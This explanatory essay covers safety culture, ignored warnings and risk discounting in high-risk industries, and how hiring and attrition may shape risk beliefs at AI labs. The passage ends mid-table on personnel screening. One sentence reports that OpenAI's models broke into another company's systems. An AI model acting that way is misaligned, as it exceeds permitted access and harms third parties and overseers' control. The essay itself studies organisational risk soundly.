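# Safety culture and personnel selection in high-risk industries and AI labs

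## What safety culture is and why it matters for rare disasters

Safety culture is the shared values, beliefs and habits that determine how much weight an organisation gives safety when it conflicts with other goals, such as cost or speed. The idea matters most in industries where serious accidents are rare but can kill many people, such as nuclear power, aviation, spaceflight, oil refining and chemicals. Investigators of the worst accidents in these industries have often found that someone in the organisation already knew of the danger, but the organisation had not changed what it was doing.

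### Where the term comes from

The term "safety culture" dates from the aftermath of the April 1986 reactor explosion at Chernobyl, a Soviet nuclear power station. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of outside experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it later that year in INSAG-1, its summary of the post-accident review meeting. The group used the term again in 1988 but still left its meaning open. INSAG-4, *Safety Culture* (1991), defined it as whatever in an organisation and its people ensures that safety issues, "as an overriding priority", get "the attention warranted by their significance".

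The definition covers structure as well as attitude. Managers have to supply a framework: a written policy that puts safety above production and schedules when they conflict, clear lines of responsibility, enough experienced staff to work without undue haste, and internal units that check safety practice and report to senior management. Staff then have to respond with a questioning attitude, because INSAG's members thought good procedures were not enough if people followed them mechanically. They predicted that everyone would respond, "But this is what we do already", so they looked for tangible signs of safety culture and added a long list of questions for self-examination, which they did not want anyone to use as a yes/no checklist. Seven years later the IAEA (1998) acknowledged that the definition had become widely known but that nobody had adequately summarised how to apply it.

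"Overriding priority" cannot mean that safety comes first in every decision. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) points out that an airline can be completely safe only by not flying, and companies must make money to survive. Cultures differ in how much priority they give safety relative to those other goals. A company sacrifices nothing by issuing a safety policy until somebody with stop authority, meaning the power to halt an operation or launch on safety grounds, uses that authority despite a deadline.

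Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what staff say in surveys about how seriously their organisation takes safety. Edgar Schein, an organisational theorist whose scheme the National Academies use, divided culture into three levels. The top level is what people can see, such as who gets rewarded and how conflicts are settled. The second is the values that the organisation professes. The third is shared assumptions so familiar that members cannot readily put them into words. A survey measures the surface of a culture at one moment, and staff can hardly report assumptions they do not know they hold.

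### Warnings that changed nothing

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people knew of the hazards before Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical leak and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. They call it a common misconception that major accidents are freak events.

The British sociologist Barry Turner had worked out the pattern half a century earlier. In 1976 he compared three disasters using public inquiry reports, and two years later he developed the results in his book *Man-Made Disasters*. He called the pattern a failure of foresight. In his model, as the review article *Barry Turner* describes it, an organisation begins with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions that fit them. An incubation period follows, which can last for years, in which events that contradict the beliefs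 accumulate but go unnoticed or are not understood. Eventually an incident combines with the accumulated faults and exposes a gap in defences that everybody had thought secure. The disaster follows, then the rescue, and finally a readjustment of beliefs, often through a public inquiry. Turner thought it relatively unimportant what the last error was, because so much else was already wrong.

He gave four reasons why people don't notice the events of the incubation period. First, they hold rigid beliefs, attend to a "decoy" problem that hides a bigger one, and disregard complaints from outsiders. Second, information goes astray in complicated situations. Third, regulations become outdated or forgotten, so no one pays attention to breaches. Fourth, people are reluctant to fear the worst.

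The Aberfan disaster shows much of this. On 21 October 1966 a tip, or heap of colliery waste, collapsed above the Welsh village of Aberfan, engulfed the junior school and killed 116 children and 28 adults. The tip stood on a stream marked on the Ordnance Survey map, and it had slipped several times before. Colliery managers and tip workers knew that it was unstable, and the borough council had complained about it. But the industry's best people concentrated on the work underground, and the mechanical engineers in charge of the tips had only a layman's understanding of what keeps a tip standing. Managers also believed that the real hazard was tailings, a fine waste from coal processing, and that it had gone once they stopped tipping tailings on the site. A UK government summary quotes the tribunal of inquiry as describing a "failure to heed clear warnings".

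Turner's cases establish that ignored warnings commonly precede disasters, but not how often an ignored warning leads to one. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist best known for his theory of "normal accidents", observed that inquiries examine only the systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. Any large organisation presumably has many unanswered complaints that no disaster followed. Turner himself cautioned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight. An unanswered warning is therefore a reason to investigate, but not yet proof that the danger is real.

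Organisations do not reliably learn even after a disaster. Pidgeon and O'Leary (2000), in *Man-made disasters*, name two common barriers: difficulties with information, and the politics of blame. Both concern how organisations handle bad news, which the American sociologist Ron Westrum describes on a scale. In a pathological organisation, leaders care most about their own power, and people hoard information or use it as a weapon. In a bureaucratic one, leaders care about rules and departmental turf, so news travels through the standard channels or gets stuck in them. In a generative one, leaders care about the mission, and people get the news to whoever needs it. According to *Westrum Typology*, a web page that reproduces the scale, pathological organisations punish people who bring bad news, bureaucratic ones neglect them and generative ones train them.

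Two of Westrum's medical examples show how differently organizations respond to signs of a problem. In 1999, a Massachusetts hospital discovered 20 wrong diagnoses among 279 prostate biopsies. It reported the problem to the state, announced an outside audit of about 6,000 more biopsies and sent 88,000 letters to patients. In the early 1980s, Canadian blood authorities played down suspicions that HIV had entered the national supply and kept distributing potentially contaminated stock after heat-treated supplies had become available.

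The scale describes real differences in how news travels, but the evidence that it predicts safety is weaker. Amy Edmondson studied nursing teams in eight hospital departments and found a tenfold difference in the number of errors they reported. Teams whose supervisors encouraged openness reported the most, but they may have recorded more of their errors without making or catching more. A 1986 study linked cooperation in intensive care units to lower mortality, but a follow-up failed to confirm the link. Still, when a unit reports few errors, it may be making few, or its staff may be afraid to report them. Aviation regulators therefore put great weight on a just culture, under which staff can report honest mistakes without punishment but are still punished for recklessness.

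### Why a good injury record tells so little

Slips, falls and vehicle accidents usually hurt one worker at a time. A major hazard, such as a refinery unit full of flammable liquid under pressure, is a source of rare, very large accidents. The oil company BP is the standard example of confusing these two kinds of risk.

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Contract workers had just returned from a lunch celebrating the site's excellent injury record, according to findings by the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents (reported in Insurance Journal, 2012). On 20 April 2010, executives flew to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to commend the workforce for having had no injuries that caused a missed day of work. The well blew out that day, killing 11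 people and injuring 17, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

After the Texas City explosion, BP set up an outside panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine all five of its American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) accepted that the company had significantly improved personal safety. But managers took the falling injury rate as a sign that process safety (the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions) was also in order, which gave them "a false sense of confidence". Chemical Safety Board investigators, whose report is quoted in ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007), found that warning signs had been present for several years. They also counted 23 deaths at the refinery in the 30 years before the explosion, so the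 site's safety record looked good only by the injury rate that managers were watching.

The argument extends beyond BP. In Safety+Health's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'*, a defender of the refining industry cites its rate of 1.1 recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2008, compared with 5 in manufacturing as a whole. Bill Hoyle, a former head of investigations at the Chemical Safety Board, replied that Texas City also had a very low rate while its process safety programme was "in shambles".

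Injuries and disasters have different causes. Handrails and safe driving prevent injuries, while inspecting pipes for corrosion and keeping alarms working prevent explosions. A manager can do one well and neglect the other. Disasters, unlike injuries, also happen too rarely to track by counting. Imagine two plants, one with a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophic explosion each year and the other with a 1 per cent chance. The safer plant has about a 98 per cent chance of going 20 years without an explosion, and the more dangerous one has about an 82 per cent chance, so two decades without an explosion hardly help an inspector tell them apart. Cheryl MacKenzie, who led the Chemical Safety Board's investigation of Deepwater Horizon, told ISHN, a safety trade magazine, that even years without an incident do not rule out a catastrophe tomorrow.

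A low injury rate is worth having for its own sake, and nothing in these cases suggests that plants with few injuries explode more often. But judging a major hazard requires other evidence, including near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are more frequent than disasters and share some of their causes. The panel found that the system at BP's refineries did not ensure timely compliance with the company's own standards in some areas, including near-miss investigations.

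### Three routes to risk discounting

Risk discounting means giving a foreseeable danger less weight in decisions than the available evidence supports. The term doesn't cover dangers that nobody could have foreseen or risks that people weighed fairly and decided to take. Organisations come to discount risks through selection, reward and habit.

A selection effect is a difference between a group and the population it came from, caused by who joins and who leaves. Suppose ten engineers put the chance of a disaster at 1 per cent, 2 per cent and so on up to 10 per cent. Their average is 5.5 per cent. If the three most worried engineers resign, the average drops to 4 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind and no new evidence has come in. The new average may be more accurate if those three were exaggerating, but we can't tell from their departures alone whether they were. Critics can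 also leave because they are dismissed. According to The Conversation, marine experts and at least one employee of the submersible company OceanGate warned that its vessel Titan risked catastrophic failure without rigorous testing, and the company later dismissed the employee. Titan failed on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic in 2023, killing all five people on board.

Reward concerns the behaviour that an organisation's incentives encourage. Production pressure, the push from schedules, costs and competitors to deliver sooner or more cheaply, has a built-in advantage over caution because the gain from an early launch is visible this quarter, while nobody sees the accident that a delay prevented. Kroll and colleagues write that people in engineering organisations often regard safety work as something that adds cost and delays projects. They cite Boeing, where business pressure led the company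 to suppress safety activities around a new subsystem of its 737 MAX aircraft. Reward also affects whether staff speak up. A chilling effect occurs when staff keep silent about dangers because they expect to suffer for speaking, and a few careers that stall after an awkward question are enough to produce one.

Habit reflects what people have come to see as normal. When someone departs from a safety standard and nothing goes wrong, the departure can become the new standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the Challenger accident. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel found instances at all five refineries where serious deviations from safe practice were tolerated. It also described how people grow complacent and "can forget to be afraid" when time passes without an accident.

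None of the three routes requires bad people. The engineer who resigns over a danger is acting honourably, and so may be the colleague who stays because the danger seems small. A manager who meets a production target is doing the job as the company defines it. People who conclude from experience that a shortcut is harmless are usually learning in the ordinary way. The BP panel could not establish that the company had ever deliberately withheld safety money to save costs, but it found that resources for process safety had not always been adequate. Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, took the warnings about Titan as "a serious personal insult" and then died aboard it, so he probably did not believe them. The Aberfan tribunal blamed "Not villains but decent men", but it still held the National Coal Board responsible and named nine of its staff. Because decent people can also discount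 risk, a board that checks only for villains will approve an organisation in which all three routes are open.

### AI labs and the risks their leaders name

AI labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of their leaders have said publicly that the technology carries catastrophic risk, meaning a small or uncertain chance of harm too large to repair. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists the risks in more detail and at every scale: people misusing a model, for instance for cyberattacks; a model behaving in ways its makers did not intend, for instance by pursuing the wrong goal;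 thieves stealing a model or its users' data; and harm from the way people live with the technology, such as addiction. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of extinction as speculation that draws attention away from how harm arises in real systems, but they see familiar preconditions of disaster in information technology companies, including permanent rush, weak internal controls and a culture of "no bad news".

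## Who applies, who is hired and who stays

Selection effects can lead a workforce to underestimate a danger even if every member is honest and competent. This can happen whenever people's views of the danger affect whether they accept a job and how long they keep it.

### A worked example

Suppose an industry runs a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Many qualified people estimate this risk, and their estimates are spread evenly from 0 to 20 per cent, so the average is correct even though most of the individual estimates are wrong.

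A company offers all of them jobs. People who put the risk above 12 per cent decline, so the estimates of those who join run from 0 to 12 per cent and average 6. Later, those who put the risk above 8 per cent become troubled by the work and leave. The estimates of those who stay run from 0 to 8 per cent and average 4.

| Group | People, per 100 in the pool | Range of estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
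| Everyone who considered joining | 100 | 0–20% | 10% |
| Joiners | 60 | 0–12% | 6% |
| Stayers | 40 | 0–8% | 4% |

Although nobody in the table changed their mind, a board that surveyed the remaining staff would get an average estimate of less than half the true risk. None of them would put the risk above 8 per cent, and the board might easily mistake their agreement for evidence that the average was right.

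The result depends on several assumptions, above all that the original average was right. If the true risk is 4 per cent, the stayers are accurate and the people who refused overestimated it. Only evidence about the danger can show which average is more accurate.

The example also assumes that people act only on their estimates. Real people care about pay, colleagues and interesting work too. If half of those above 12 per cent join anyway, 80 people join instead of 60, and their average estimate is 8.5 per cent. If estimates don't influence where people work, there is no selection effect.

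The example also assumes that nobody learns anything. Suppose that working at the company moves everyone's estimate halfway towards the truth. The joiners' estimates then run from 5 to 11 per cent, and once those with estimates above 8 per cent leave, the remaining estimates average 6.5 per cent. That is still too low, but much closer to the truth than 4 per cent. But colleagues may instead move towards one another's opinions, which narrows the range without correcting it.

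Finally, worry might attract people to the work. If those who put the risk below 8 per cent see no point in the work and stay away, while everybody else joins, the staff's estimates average 14 per cent and they overestimate the danger. This could easily happen in an organisation set up to deal with a danger.

### Research on how people sort themselves

The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition model, set out in "The People Make the Place" (1987), describes how an organisation's members become more alike over time. People are attracted to organisations that share their goals and whose members resemble them, organisations select applicants who seem to fit, and hires who turn out not to fit leave. Schneider warned that an organisation of similar people may fail to notice when its surroundings change.

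In 1998 Schneider and three colleagues tested the prediction on about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations, using a personality questionnaire. Managers in the same organisation resembled one another more than chance would explain. This supports the model's predicted outcome, but data from a single point in time cannot separate the effects of who applies, who is hired and who stays. The study also measured personality rather than judgments of risk, and people with similar personalities can disagree about whether a reactor is safe.

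In "Rational Overoptimism" (2004), the economist Eric Van den Steen showed that people who choose sensibly will still tend to be too optimistic about what they have chosen. They start with different beliefs and pick the option that looks best to them, so they are especially likely to pick one that they overrate. Suppose three companies each deserve a score of 50 out of 100 for carefulness. A job-seeker's guesses about them fall anywhere between 40 and 60, and the job-seeker joins the company with the highest guess. On average, the job-seeker will have given that company a 55 and the other two 47.5. The staff of all three companies will therefore believe that their own employer is the most careful, although all three are equally careful.

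Van den Steen's later paper, "On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)" (2010), explains why such beliefs become uniform within a firm. If results depend on good decisions, managers prefer to hire people who agree with them about what a good decision is, and applicants prefer managers who agree with them. Colleagues then learn from the same experiences. A shared belief about danger can therefore be a product of hiring, even though everyone involved is acting reasonably from their own perspective.

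"Overconfidence and Excess Entry" (1999), by Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo, reports an experiment suggesting that people often don't allow for this even when they think about it. Students in groups of 12 to 16 decided, without consulting one another, whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight successful entrants. The successful entrants shared $50 according to rank; with four places, for example, they received $20, $15, $10 and $5. Each further entrant lost $10, and those who stayed out neither gained nor lost. With four places and nine entrants, the entrants as a group would break even.

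In some rounds the experimenters assigned the ranks at random, and in others they based them on a test of skill, such as a trivia quiz. More students entered when skill counted. For half of the sessions, the experimenters had announced beforehand that people who were good at trivia could earn more, so the participants were people who thought they were good at it. In these sessions even more of them entered the skill rounds, and the entrants lost money on average. They did not allow enough for their competitors having volunteered for the same reason they had. Camerer and Lovallo called this mistake "reference group neglect".

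The experiment is relevant to the board in the worked example, although losing $10 over a quiz is far less serious than misjudging a catastrophe, and the participants could not talk to one another as colleagues do. An employee who puts the risk at 5 per cent and finds that nearby colleagues agree should ask how far that agreement reflects who applied, who was hired and who stayed.

### Signs that worried people avoid or leave AI labs

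Vojtech Kovarik, an AI safety researcher, applied the argument about hiring to AI labs in the blog post *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*. He imagines a lab with two options. One has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world but no other downside. The other is certain to lose the lab 20 per cent of its market share. A lab that cared only about money would take the gamble, because it would lose no more if the world ended than if it went bankrupt. Its employees would presumably object. But if people's estimates of the risk vary at random and the lab hires those whose estimates are low enough, its employees will sincerely believe that the gamble is good for them too.

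Kovarik expects most of this to happen without anyone planning it, as companies settle on hiring practices that suit their business. He also lists other ways a company can act against its employees' wishes, such as hiring people too shy to speak up, replacing dissenters one at a time, or keeping apart the teams that each know one piece of the danger. He offers the list as proof that such a company is possible, but accepts that the forces in real labs might on balance favour responsible behaviour.

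Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied in the discussion of Kovarik's post that selective hiring is "very real". He wrote that many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who care a lot often become very stressed and leave. He estimated that the vast majority of the staff do not regard extinction as a serious possibility. Gao thought secrecy between teams mattered little. He also thought that OpenAI hardly ever dismissed people for their concerns, and that most of those who left had felt sidelined or unhappy. He wrote this before October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for reasons that are disputed.

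The departures of 2024 fit Gao's personal impressions. By mid-May, eight people known for their concern about AI safety had recently left OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The best known were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team's work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI then closed the team and spread its work across the company.

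They left for different reasons. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also complained that his team was struggling to get enough computing power, though the company had promised it 20 per cent of its total. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly once it came close to building human-level AI. OpenAI reportedly dismissed two of the eight, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, and Transformer gives no reason for some of the other departures. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied to Leike that they were willing to delay releases until models met their safety standard.

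Eight departures could barely change the average opinion at OpenAI, which had more than 700 employees at the time. Even if the eight had all put the risk of catastrophe at 50 per cent and everyone else had put it at 5 per cent, their leaving would have lowered the company's average by only about half a percentage point. The effect on particular groups was far greater, and a board that looks only at company-wide averages will miss it. Transformer counted ten people, excluding administrators and communications staff, whom OpenAI had credited on a December 2023 post about safety research grants. Five months later, three of them remained.

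In 2026, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels also left Google DeepMind's safety team, both citing the speed of AI development, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026). Engels had also turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and went instead to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. He therefore took both steps in the worked example, refusing to join and leaving. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. He said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had been there for four months and left two months before any of his shares vested. Few people who share his worries will give up that much money, which is a reason to think the cut-offs in real labs are softer than in the example.

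Surveys show a broader pattern, although none samples a lab's staff. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about their beliefs and their knowledge of safety research. The least worried were also the least familiar with its ideas. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI was 3.57 out of 5 among engineers and researchers in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers.

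Ignorance may make people complacent, but it could equally be that people who aren't worried have little reason to read about safety. In any case, 77 per cent of all Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. His sample is also small and lopsided. Only about one in ten of the people he emailed replied, about 16 per cent of the respondents worked in industry, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The clearest sorting in the data is by occupation. People who worry about AI go into safety research, but the data don't show whether they do so inside or outside the labs.

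Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, compared 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI with 212 members of the public. Among the public, 83 per cent thought that AI's present effect on society was negative, against 46 per cent of the practitioners. A selection effect could explain this gap, but so could better knowledge of the technology or a good salary from working on it. Nearly half of the practitioners thought their own field's effect was negative and still worked in it, so disapproval evidently does not make everyone leave.

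### Signs that worry brings people in

Fear of AI led people to found some of the leading labs. OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they feared that AI might escape human control and did not trust a profit-making company to build it, according to Axios. In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, pledging a more safety-centred approach, Global News reports. Leike also joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. Counting only departures from OpenAI would therefore overstate the industry's loss of people worried about AI, since many of them moved to other labs.

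Anthropic also seems to look for people who worry about safety when it hires. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires* reports, third-hand, that the company asks candidates in interviews how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for the sake of safety and its shares fell to zero. Candidates can guess which answer the interviewer hopes for. Still, selecting for such worry is the opposite of the selection that Kovarik described.

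Two senior Anthropic researchers supported part of Coxon's account of the company, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. The questions differ, and two safety leads cannot represent a whole company. But if worried employees tended to leave, as in the worked example, the senior staff should be the least worried, which is the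 opposite of what Marks described.

The largest public sign of concern came in July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research might soon be largely automated and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace AI development. The signers included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Gao also signed, and wrote of a "deadly race" that no company was willing to leave on its own. One version of the page listed 1,171 signers, and Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, later gave the number as 1,324.

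Andrew Trask calculated the share of staff who signed by dividing the number of signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

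The employee counts behind these percentages are doubtful. Free Press Journal, citing Fortune, estimates that Anthropic has "more than 2,500" employees. If the true figure were close to 2,500, about 22 per cent would have signed. A LinkedIn count also includes salespeople and office staff, who may not have heard of the statement in time. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on prominent people, among whom the share who signed was much higher than 4 per cent.

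Signing was also easy, because the statement doesn't call for a slowdown now and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some signers had reservations. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, complained that the wording played down the danger. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, kept their names off the public list, according to akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier*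 (2026).

Nine months earlier, a more demanding statement got a very different response. The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. Only six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind signed it, and none of the companies' leaders did, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). Opinion may have shifted in between, because in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. But the gap between six signatures and 546 at Anthropic mostly shows that petitions are a poor way to judge how much risk people see, since someone may be very worried and still oppose a ban.

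In the same discussion, Gao compared OpenAI's staff with the average Amazon employee, who presumably has no strong opinions about the future of delivery drones. On this account, most people see their work as just a job. They care about money, pleasant colleagues and their families, and feel no need to settle deep disagreements about the future with their coworkers. If that is right, most lab employees never made an estimate that could stop them from joining or lead them to leave, and the worked example describes only a minority.

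Another participant objected that indifference had not always been normal at OpenAI, whose founders held strong views. Growth can explain much of the change. Gao said the company had roughly doubled every year he had been there. After three doublings, the original staff make up only one eighth of the company even if none of them leaves. Gao added that newcomers from Google or Amazon tend to cluster and bring their old culture with them. Who a fast-growing lab hires will therefore probably affect the average attitude of its staff more than a handful of resignations will.

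Overall, the evidence suggests sorting between labs, with Anthropic attracting more worried people than OpenAI does. It does not support a single selection effect that runs in the same direction at all AI labs. According to Nolan, Coxon, who had worked at both, thought that OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart, whereas Anthropic's understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

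If he is right, Anthropic's selection effect may concern a different belief, namely that the company makes things better. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous will join a lab only if they also believe this about the lab. The staff could then judge the danger correctly and still overrate their company's ability to reduce it, as Van den Steen's model predicts. A participant in the discussion of Kovarik's post found it worrying that people in so many AI companies believe theirs would use power better than whoever would replace it, which can't be true of all of them.

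### Should worried people join?

People who agree about the risks of AI have argued for years over whether worried people should join the labs. Staying away may help make a lab the careless organisation they fear, but joining may help it build something dangerous.

Remmelt Ellen makes the case for refusing in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post about OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Ellen argues that safety research makes AI models easier to sell, because predictable models are better products, and that studying dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Managers can also move safety researchers to product work, and the researchers then have to comply or leave. Ellen adds that long hours among well-paid colleagues are bad for independent judgement, and that a lab that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealists for the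 rest of its work.

80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that lists jobs at AI labs, replied that a lab job, even one outside safety, could be the best career step for some of its readers. Its published advice is more guarded, urging enormous care before joining any organisation that might do great harm and saying that whether to join depends on the person and the role. Ellen countered that many people click on a job listing without reading the advice.

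Another participant in the thread argued that if a worried person turns down a job, somebody less worried will take it and the work will go ahead anyway. Beliefs within a group tend to converge, the participant reasoned, so an organisation will end up more cautious if some of its members keep arguing for caution. This participant favoured taking even ordinary engineering jobs, because an engineer's warning is harder to dismiss than a safety researcher's, which colleagues can treat as part of the job.

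In the worked example, replacing someone who puts the risk at 6 per cent with someone who puts it at 16 per cent would raise a ten-person team's average estimate by one point. But the new person's estimate is well above the level at which people leave. The argument for joining works only if worried people can bear to stay and someone listens to them, and both Gao and Leike describe how hard that can be.

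Ellen objects that the argument treats each decision separately. One refusal changes little, but if career advisers and a whole community of researchers stopped recommending the labs, the public would notice, and the labs would lose some of their good reputation. Public resignations have a similar effect. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios, and he could hardly have reached that audience from inside a lab.

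The personal choice rests on a claim about whole companies, that a careful lab at the front of the race is better than the careless one that would otherwise be there. This claim was part of the reason for founding Anthropic, and Coxon found it to be the prevailing theory among its staff. It could be true, but an additional strong competitor may make everyone go faster. Suppose that a careless leader would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 12 per cent and a careful one with a probability of 8 per cent. If the careful lab's entry speeds up the race enough to add one percentage point to the risk whoever leads, it has to raise the chance of a careful leader by more than 25 percentage points to reduce the overall risk. If the risks from careful and careless leaders differ by only two points, it has to raise that chance by more than 50 points.

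The argument for joining therefore depends on how much the careful lab differs from its rivals, and the lab's own staff are badly placed to judge this, since they chose the lab for being better. The lab's conduct is better evidence than their opinion. In late 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, also wrote that the company would stop if it ever believed that AI could not be built safely. The delay counts for more than the statement because it costs money. But OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model in September after its researchers raised safety concerns, so willingness to wait does not set Anthropic apart. The OpenAI case does support the argument for joining, since worried researchers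 evidently had some influence there.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared it would have to later. He also thought there was sometimes excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which made it easier to justify pressing on. Someone considering a job at a careful lab could write down, before their first pay cheque, what the lab would have to do to make them leave.

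### Which data would measure the effect

Resignation letters and petitions come from people who chose to speak. To measure a selection effect, a lab or its auditor would have to ask everyone, at several points, how likely they think it is that this technology will cause a catastrophe within ten years. A second question should ask how much they think the company itself raises or lowers that risk, a belief that may matter more at a lab like Anthropic.

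| Stage | What to record | What would suggest a selection effect |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Estimates of applicants and of qualified people who chose not to apply | Non-applicants are more worried |
| Job offer | Estimates of successful and rejected candidates with similar skills | Rejected candidates are more worried |
| Acceptance | Estimates and reasons of those who decline | Decliners are more worried |
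| Every year | Each person's new estimate, linked to the old one | Estimates stay the same while the average moves |
| Departure | Last estimate, reason for leaving, next employer | Worried people leave sooner |

The survey has to link each person's answers from one year to the next. Suppose the average estimate falls from 6 to 4 per cent in a year. As in the worked example, a third of the staff, whose estimates averaged 10 per cent, may have left while nobody else changed their mind. Or nobody may have left, and everyone may have lowered their estimate by two points because they had learned something reassuring or grown used to the danger. An ordinary anonymous survey would give the same two averages in both cases.

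Candidates will slant their answers if an interviewer can see them, and so will employees if their manager can. An outside body should therefore hold the individual records and give the company only totals. Exit interviews have a similar weakness, because people who leave may still have money at stake. According to Transformer, Kokotajlo said that he had given up his equity in OpenAI to remain free to criticise it. Reasons for leaving can also be hard to classify. Global News reported that when Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in 2026, he wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises and that it is hard to let values govern actions. He also wrote that he wanted to study poetry. Comparing the departure rates of more and less worried staff avoids having to decide why each person left.

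If 10 per cent of a lab's employees leave in a normal year, 20 departures among 200 very worried employees would be unremarkable, but 30 would be hard to attribute to chance. Among 20 such employees, an auditor could learn nothing from three departures instead of the expected two. For small safety teams, the auditor therefore needs records over several years or a closer look at each case.

A reader of Kovarik's post proposed simpler questions that a prospective employee could also ask. Does concern about catastrophic risk come up in hiring, and does it count for or against a candidate? How often do people openly disagree with the company's direction? Of those who did, how many are on the same team two years later, and how many are still at the company?

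Kovarik agreed that the answers would be useful, but pointed out that selection can work indirectly, for instance when interviewers judge "culture fit" without mentioning risk. He also saw the danger that someone who finds no selection effect in the data can always claim it works even more indirectly. An auditor should therefore decide how large a difference would count as a selection effect before looking at the figures, and accept the result if the difference is smaller.

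## Screening people for dangerous work

Screening is deliberate, unlike most selection effects. An employer examines people before trusting them with dangerous work, and usually again later. Nuclear weapons sites, power reactors, airlines and the US nuclear navy have done this for decades. Most of their examiners look for illness, intoxication, dishonesty or disloyalty, and few test how well a person judges danger.

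| Scheme | What examiners look for | Who decides | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Reliability Program (US nuclear weapons work) | Illness, addiction, deceit, security risk | Senior federal manager at the site, or a delegate | Every 12 months |
| Access to US power reactors | Untrustworthiness, personality disturbance, criminal record | Reviewing official at the operating company | Supervisor's review yearly, records every three or five years |
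| Fitness for duty at US power reactors | Drugs, alcohol, fatigue | Operating company, after a doctor reviews test results | Random tests all year |
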